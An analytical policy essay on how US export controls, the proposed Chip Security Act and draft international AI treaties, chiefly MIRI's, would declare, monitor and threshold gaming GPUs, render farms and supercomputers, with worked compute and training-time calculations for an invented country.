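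Exporters also have to check the intended use before they sell, by obtaining information about how the data center screens its customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. This gives both companies a reason to keep records. The check still depends on the data center's account of its customers, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could arrange for that account to be false.

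The same rule exempts some chips by use, allowing them to serve restricted companies without a license if they run only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for users of shops and social media. Holland & Knight explain that the system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and that the exemption requires an online report to BIS. The exemption resembles the one for uranium in non-nuclear use, but the chips remain fully usable for other purposes. Recommender systems are often neural networks, so an inspector who found the chips training a model would still have to establish what kind of model it was.

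### Reporting large clusters

The United States came closest to requiring domestic declarations of AI hardware in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make owners report the location and total computing power of any large cluster. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, if they were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and if the cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

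The order did not specify a precision or exclude operations that a chip skips, so the number of H100s depended on the line of the data sheet:

- Dense 16-bit arithmetic: 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s
- 8-bit arithmetic, counting skipped operations: 10^20 ÷ (3,958 × 10^12) ≈ 25,300 H100s

In September 2024, BIS proposed a detailed rule that would have required owners to report every quarter and raised the network condition to 300 gigabits per second. The proposal also did not count skipped operations, which put the computing threshold at about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. It would have affected only a few of the largest AI companies. Home computers and ordinary render farms would have been far below the computing threshold, and their networks would have been too slow.

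It was unclear whether the words "for training AI" covered scientific computers. They could refer to the owner's purpose, which would exclude a machine built for simulations, or to the kind of arithmetic to measure, which would include any machine able to do enough of it. El Capitan's chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second with skipped operations included, and 8.7 × 10^19 without them. Even if the owner's purpose did not matter, a private company with an identical machine would have exceeded the order's threshold only on the broadest count, not on the one BIS proposed.

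President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule, so the rule provides no evidence about whether owners would have reported accurately or how BIS would have judged purpose.

### Bills to track exported chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips are still where they should be. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible.

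In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed either bill.

Whether the act would cover gaming cards depends on its final definition. The 2025 text defined the chips by reference to 3A090 and related entries, which would cover an RTX 5090 sold abroad but not the RTX 5090 D. CSIS described a draft that excluded consumer hardware and so would cover neither card.

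Even good location tracking would not show what a chip is used for. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the bill addresses chips that are sold legally and later diverted to China. A location signal can reveal diversion because the chips move. It would not reveal that a supercomputer had switched from weather forecasting to training a language model, because the chips would stay in the same place.

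Another weakness of the inspection option is that owners may know when audits will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 requires "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can return borrowed chips the day before. The IAEA's selective visits to declared uranium stores are harder to predict.

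### A purchase that passes every test

Suppose an animation studio in China buys 3,000 RTX 4090 Ds and says it will use them to render films. Each card has a TPP of 4,707, so the performance test does not cover it. Together the cards have 14.1 million TPP, more than the amount of rented computing that BIS now restricts, but 3A090 applies to each chip separately.

The marketing test does not help either, because it depends on how Nvidia markets the card, and Nvidia sells it to gamers. What the studio keeps in its warehouse makes no difference. The studio's statement about rendering may also be true on the day of the purchase. If the studio starts training models a year later, it has no duty to tell BIS, because the change-of-use rule applies only to chips that 3A090 covers.

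## How draft AI agreements would treat chips not used for AI

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would apply to the animation studio's 3,000 cards if China joined. The drafters, Scher and colleagues, believe superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and want to stop countries from developing it, possibly for decades. The treaty would require the studio to declare its cards regardless of what it used them for. The studio would probably also have to move them to a building that inspectors monitor, because they amount to fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Other work on AI treaties focuses on data-center chips and mostly sets gaming cards aside.

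### Which chips and clusters the MIRI draft covers

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define AI chips as those designed mainly for AI, and say the term may include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. The exact list is left to an unwritten annex. Because no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, the draft sets a threshold for total capacity, and inspectors must monitor any set of chips above it that could train or run AI models. This would include render farms with gaming cards, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example. Bitcoin ASICs would not be monitored, but their makers would need permission to export them to countries outside the treaty, because the draft also controls such exports of any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process.

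A "covered chip cluster" exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, meaning it has more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of memory. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host computers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network.

The draft also states the speed limit both in 16-bit FLOP/s and in TPP, the measure used in US export rules. The two versions agree for an H100 but differ by a factor of two for gaming cards. The table shows how many cards of each type would put a site over each limit.

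| Card | By 16-bit FLOP/s | By TPP | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 (8 GB) | 390 | 195 | 161 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 96 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 76 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 32 | 32 | 14 |

A gaming café with 60 RTX 4090s would count as a covered cluster under two of the three criteria, although Scher and colleagues meant the limit to have little effect on consumers. They included the memory criterion to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. That criterion is too strict for old mining cards, since 161 cards with 8 GB each and slow links are much less useful for training than 16 H100s with about the same total memory.

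### How long 16 H100s take to reach the training limits

The draft's limits on training apply only to computing that adjusts an AI model's parameters, so a climate simulation can use any number of operations. The chips it runs on are still subject to the cluster rules.

Under the draft agreement, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first report it, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft prohibits new runs above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of these were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and anyone can download them.

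If a developer breaks these limits without authorisation, the parties assume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. As with the phrase "for purposes unknown" in the IAEA's definition of diversion, inspectors don't have to prove intent.

At 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would reach the lowest and highest limits in about two weeks and four years:

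- 10^22 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days
- 10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 126 million seconds, or 4 years

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

| Training limit | What happens above it | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 14.6 days | 7.3 days |
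| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training runs | 4 years | 2 years |

The drafters accept that somebody could exceed 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips, but think it would be "somewhat impractical" to reach 10^24. The limit in the middle row is easier to exceed. With 16 undeclared H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, a group could give a powerful public model a prohibited amount of further training in two and a half to five months.

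### Whether 16 is too low

One reader of the draft objected that 16 H100s are far too few to be dangerous. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take those chips nearly 2,000 years, or about 200 years if better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of ten. The reader suggested allowing 64 H100s, which would take about 50 years even with those better methods.

The drafters replied that they had chosen the number to protect a much lower training limit, 10^24 FLOP, and that 8-bit training was the better assumption. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which models are dangerous. At 50% utilization, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. Anyone who accepts the training limit therefore has a good reason to reject 64 chips.

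The limit could also be too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the cluster that could do the work of today's 16 H100s would shrink to:

- 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 H100s after one year
- 16 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8 after two
- 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 after three, or about four RTX 4090s

Within three years, an agreement would have to cover some gaming computers to provide the same protection. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient, including work on decentralized training and possibly on consumer hardware that trains models well. Under the draft, home computers can stay out of the declarations only as long as those restrictions hold. That would be difficult, because researchers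 have already published methods like DiLoCo and used them in large training runs.

The drafters say they might need to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, but they expect clusters below about 100 to be hard to find. A lower limit would cover more owners with harmless purposes and more clusters that inspectors would be unlikely to find.

### Declaring, moving and monitoring non-AI hardware

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. In an appendix, however, Scher and colleagues allow up to two years for registering clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A small render farm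 would be likely to miss the 120-day deadline.

Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared facility, but they would still own them and could use them remotely. The drafters consider this a modest burden because many companies already rent remote computers. That is reasonable for a film studio, which can have its scenes rendered remotely overnight, but less so for a cloud-gaming company, whose players notice delays if the GPUs are far away.

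Inspectors would then monitor the chips continuously. If they could not be confident that the chips were doing no prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off. This may be the harshest rule for people who never use AI. A laboratory whose simulations draw power in a similar pattern to AI training could lose the use of its computer until somebody found a better way to tell the two apart.

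The purpose of the hardware does matter at this stage, because the treaty's technical body would adjust its checks to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is. It would check a data center that had been used to train leading models more closely than a weather service. The IAEA similarly asks for less detail about uranium concentrate than about reactor fuel. The draft does not set out how to judge the likelihood of AI work. If the technical body relied mainly on a site's past use, a state that wanted to cheat would have reason to do its AI work at a weather service.

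The technical body could also limit how the chips operate, including their speed, memory bandwidth, links or numerical precision. A limit on precision would not take a large scientific machine off the register. Suppose a center has 4,000 H100s that can do only 64-bit arithmetic:

- Counting FLOP/s: 4,000 × 67 ÷ 989 ≈ 270 H100-equivalents
- Counting TPP: 4,000 × (67 × 64) ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,080 H100-equivalents

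Both totals are far above 16. The restriction could justify lighter checks on the center, but the center would still have to declare the machine.

The draft also allows exceptions for some kinds of AI, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions could permit supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP. They are based on use, but officials would grant them for specific activities they could oversee, which gives much more assurance than exempting a company's chips because it makes medical software.

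### Proposals that set consumer hardware aside

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors checked earlier agreements and whether similar methods could work for AI. The strongest nuclear systems, including IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, have had no known major failures, though they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. The older safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

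Each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that let governments close its gaps quickly. By this reasoning, an agreement could start with the specialised chips in data centers and add gaming cards if they became a problem.

The paper estimates that inspections would cost about as much as those states already accept for nuclear material, or less. The estimate assumes rules limited to AI development in data centers, and a footnote adds that commodity chips must not offer loopholes. The main question for gaming cards is whether a developer could do the restricted work on cards bought in a shop. If so, inspectors would have to look well beyond data centers, and the estimate would no longer hold.

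Baker and colleagues also limit their scope to large-scale computing. They propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence in addition to the three technical methods described earlier, and they consider the six methods largely independent.

Inspectors would use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data center did, then check that its declared jobs added up to that total. If the sensors indicated 100,000 chip-hours of work and the declared AI jobs accounted for 60,000, the owner would have to show that rendering or simulations accounted for the other 40,000. If the agreement let owners leave non-AI jobs out of their declarations, an owner could hide a training run in those 40,000 chip-hours. A site that runs both AI and non-AI jobs would therefore have to report its non-AI work too, at least as a total that inspectors could check.

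The most recent of these studies, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), compares eight proposals and examines the cluster size at which enforcement would stop working. It considers only AI accelerators and leaves to further research whether consumer GPUs and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect improved hardware and low-bandwidth training to make violations possible on consumer GPUs, so leaving these chips out of the study does not show that they are safe.

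MIRI's limit on cluster size is unusually low compared with those in two other proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the equivalent limit at 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Both would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, which largely explains why they can allow bigger clusters.

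Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden hardware would become impractical before the other parts of enforcement did. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment visible from above. A site with 1,000 has cooling units that look like those on hospitals and hotels, and an entire installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the four below.

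The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records also help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. No comparable record exists for gaming cards. If the owner of a render farm with 100 H100-equivalents failed to declare it, satellites would probably miss it, and there might be no sales record either.

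### Four rules applied to one invented country

This example compares the possible rules using a hypothetical country with five kinds of hardware, none of which does AI work when the agreement begins. Households own 2 million RTX 4090s, one each. A film company has a render farm, and the owner of a former Ethereum mine now rents out its cards for rendering. The country also has a national supercomputer for weather and physics, and 50 university laboratories with eight H100s each. The numbers are invented, and the table converts RTX 4090s to H100s at a ratio of six to one.

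| Holding | H100-equivalents | Declare everything | Exempt by use | Threshold of 16 per site | Additional Protocol-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million gaming cards | 333,000 | Declared | Exempt | Not declared | Not declared |
| Render farm | 100 | Declared | Exempt | Declared | Declared by site |
| Former mining site | 300 | Declared | Exempt | Declared | Declared by site |
| Supercomputer | 4,000 | Declared | Exempt | Declared | Declared by site |
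| 50 laboratories | 400 | Declared | Exempt | Not declared | Declared as a national total |
| **Total declared** | | **About 338,000** | **0** | **4,400** | **4,800** |

If the country declares everything, its list includes all 338,000 H100-equivalents, but 98.6% of them are in private homes. If 1% of households forgot to report, the 20,000 missing cards would equal more than 3,300 H100-equivalents, over eight times the combined total of the render farm and the mining site.

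If an agreement exempts chips that aren't used for AI, owners who use theirs only for other work can truthfully declare nothing. Inspectors could then be unaware of a supercomputer that, at 50% utilization, could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days.

With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents per site, only three owners would report, but their hardware makes up 92% of the computing power outside homes. Raising the threshold to 64, as the critic of MIRI's draft suggested, would cover the same three sites. A threshold of 1,000, close to Aguirre's, would cover only the supercomputer. Even with the threshold at 16, the mining company could avoid reporting by splitting its 300 H100-equivalents among 20 buildings with 15 each.

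The last rule is modelled on the one for uranium concentrate. A site above 16 reports its location. Sites with more than 2 but no more than 16 count towards a national total, which the country must report if it exceeds 16. The laboratories would therefore be included in the national total as a single figure of 400, without addresses. The mining company's 20 buildings would also count, raising the total to 700. To avoid both reporting its locations and being counted in the national total, the company would have to divide its cards among at least 150 buildings.

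The floor of 2 H100-equivalents excludes the country's largest pool of computing power from the national total. Each of the 333,000 households has a sixth of an H100-equivalent, so none of them counts. A similar floor for uranium excludes a few drums in workshops, which are usually a small part of a country's stock. In this country, the chip floor excludes nearly 70 times as much hardware as it includes.

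Lowering the floor would not help much. The floor would have to fall below one card, and the government would then need to survey 2 million homes or estimate the total from sales. A 5% error in that estimate would be almost 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times everything else in the country. Other countries could use the estimate to gauge roughly how many gamers there were, but not to find a secret cluster.

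The omission matters more if someone can make the cards work together. Recent training runs over the internet achieved 24% of the chips' rated speed. At that rate, about 2,900 RTX 4090s, or one household in 690, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if using so many cards together didn't reduce efficiency. The same number of cards would be easier to use in a warehouse. To catch stockpiles like that, MIRI's draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, or about six RTX 4090s.

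The Additional Protocol-style rule can also include an exemption, provided that it has a cap and relieves owners only of monitoring. Suppose the country may exempt up to 100 H100-equivalents nationwide but must still declare them. It could exempt the render farm or 12 of the laboratories, but not the mining site or the supercomputer, however harmless their work.

A good cap is hard to choose because any exemption large enough to help many owners would also help someone trying to cheat. A cap of 100 H100s is already generous compared with the nuclear caps, which never exceed one significant quantity, since 100 H100s at 50% utilization could reach 10^24 FLOP in under eight months. A cap of 16 would match MIRI's limit but would exempt only two laboratories.

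### Where the nuclear rules fit chips badly

Nuclear declarations work partly because turning uranium into weapon material takes months. The next table assumes 50% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. The utilization figure is optimistic for the render farm and the mining site because their gaming cards have slower links.

| Hardware in the invented country | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
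|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer (4,000) | 1.4 hours | 5.9 days |
| Former mining site (300) | 19 hours | 78 days |
| Render farm (100) | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| One laboratory (8) | 29 days | 8 years |
| All 50 laboratories together (400) | 14 hours | 59 days |

Annual reports like those on uranium concentrate would be far too infrequent to check how owners use these chips. Even MIRI's 90-day updates would be too slow, because the supercomputer could finish 15 prohibited runs between updates. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring.

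Chips at different sites can also work together without moving. Stocks of uranium must be transported before they can be combined, so a limit for each location makes sense for uranium. The 50 laboratories, with eight chips each, could work separately one day and begin a joint training run the next without any site crossing its threshold.

MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network. Under that rule, the laboratories' joint run and a run on 2,900 home computers would both be violations unless all the hardware moved to monitored facilities. The harder task is discovering that the computers are working together. A government could ask internet companies to look for the traffic, but training data compressed as heavily as in Covenant-72B might not stand out.

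The draft's other network test, based on link speed, may cover too much. If the universities share a research network of 100 gigabits per second, their laboratories would count as one cluster of 400 H100-equivalents, even if they had never run a joint program. It is also unclear whether the test covers home computers. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than connections outside data centers, but they define it as the sum of the bandwidth between separate computers. Read literally, 500 home computers with 60-megabit connections might meet the threshold, since their combined bandwidth is 30 gigabits per second. A better test would require both fast links and a common operator, but would always count computers that work jointly as a cluster.

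A graphics card also never becomes practicably irrecoverable through use, as uranium does in coloured glass; it has to be destroyed. Consistent with this, the draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it bans the resale of their parts without permission.

That strictness would be practical for a few thousand accelerators in a data center but not for 2 million households, which throw cards away, give them to relatives and sell them online. An agreement could require certified destruction only at declared sites and leave home cards unrecorded, but a dealer could then collect old cards from homes without appearing in any register.

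### Notice of changed use

If an owner can switch a chip from rendering to AI in an afternoon, one remedy is to require the owner to declare what the chip is used for and to notify inspectors before starting a different kind of work. The IAEA's de-exemption procedure and BIS's rule on foreign data centers work similarly.

MIRI's draft has no general duty to report a change in how chips are used. A developer must report a training run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it, and a country must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The 90-day register includes the connections between chips, so it would eventually show that a former mining site had installed faster links. But a declared render farm could begin running a chatbot, or training models just below 10^22 FLOP, without any special notice, so inspectors would have to detect the change themselves.

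The duty needs a trigger that an operator can measure. A fixed amount of computing would work better than a percentage of the site's capacity, because a run of 10^24 FLOP would take the invented supercomputer only 1.6% of a year. At 50% utilization, 10^22 FLOP takes one H100 about 5,600 hours, so the agreement could require notice before an owner devotes more than 5,600 H100-hours to AI work in any three months. A laboratory with eight H100s could run AI experiments on all of them for 29 days without giving notice, while the supercomputer would reach the trigger in less than an hour and a half. The trigger should count related jobs together, since an operator could otherwise avoid it by dividing a long run into short ones.

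The notice must also come well in advance, because the mining site could pass 10^22 FLOP within a day of switching to AI. A fourteen-day notice period would match the draft's period for moving chips and give inspectors time to visit or install a meter. A scientific center that alternates between simulations and AI every day could not file a notice each time, so it could file a standing declaration of the AI work it expects for the next three months, with a new notice if it needed more.

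Honest owners would do most of this work, and a government running a secret program would not file, but the duty to give notice would still make that government easier to catch. If inspectors visited the former mining site, which the country had declared as a rendering business, and found its cards training a model, the missing notice would itself be a breach, as failing to declare Iraq's concentrate plant would have been under the Additional Protocol. Without a notice rule, inspectors would have to show that the run was above a limit, which could take weeks and require access to the code.

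A truthful notice can also conceal other uses of the chips. The mining company might report that it will run existing models for customers, then use the same chips for training. The notice would therefore have to distinguish running models from training them, and inspectors would need a way to check what the company reported. The accounting that Baker and colleagues propose could help, because the company would have to match its customers' jobs to the total computing its chips performed.

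For graphics cards in homes, the duty to give notice could fall only on whoever organises them. A company like Salad knows when it switches from sending out one kind of job to another, and it could file one notice for its whole network, so households would have nothing to report. If volunteers trained a model with no company in charge, however, it is unclear who would have to give notice, and the floor would already have excluded their hardware.
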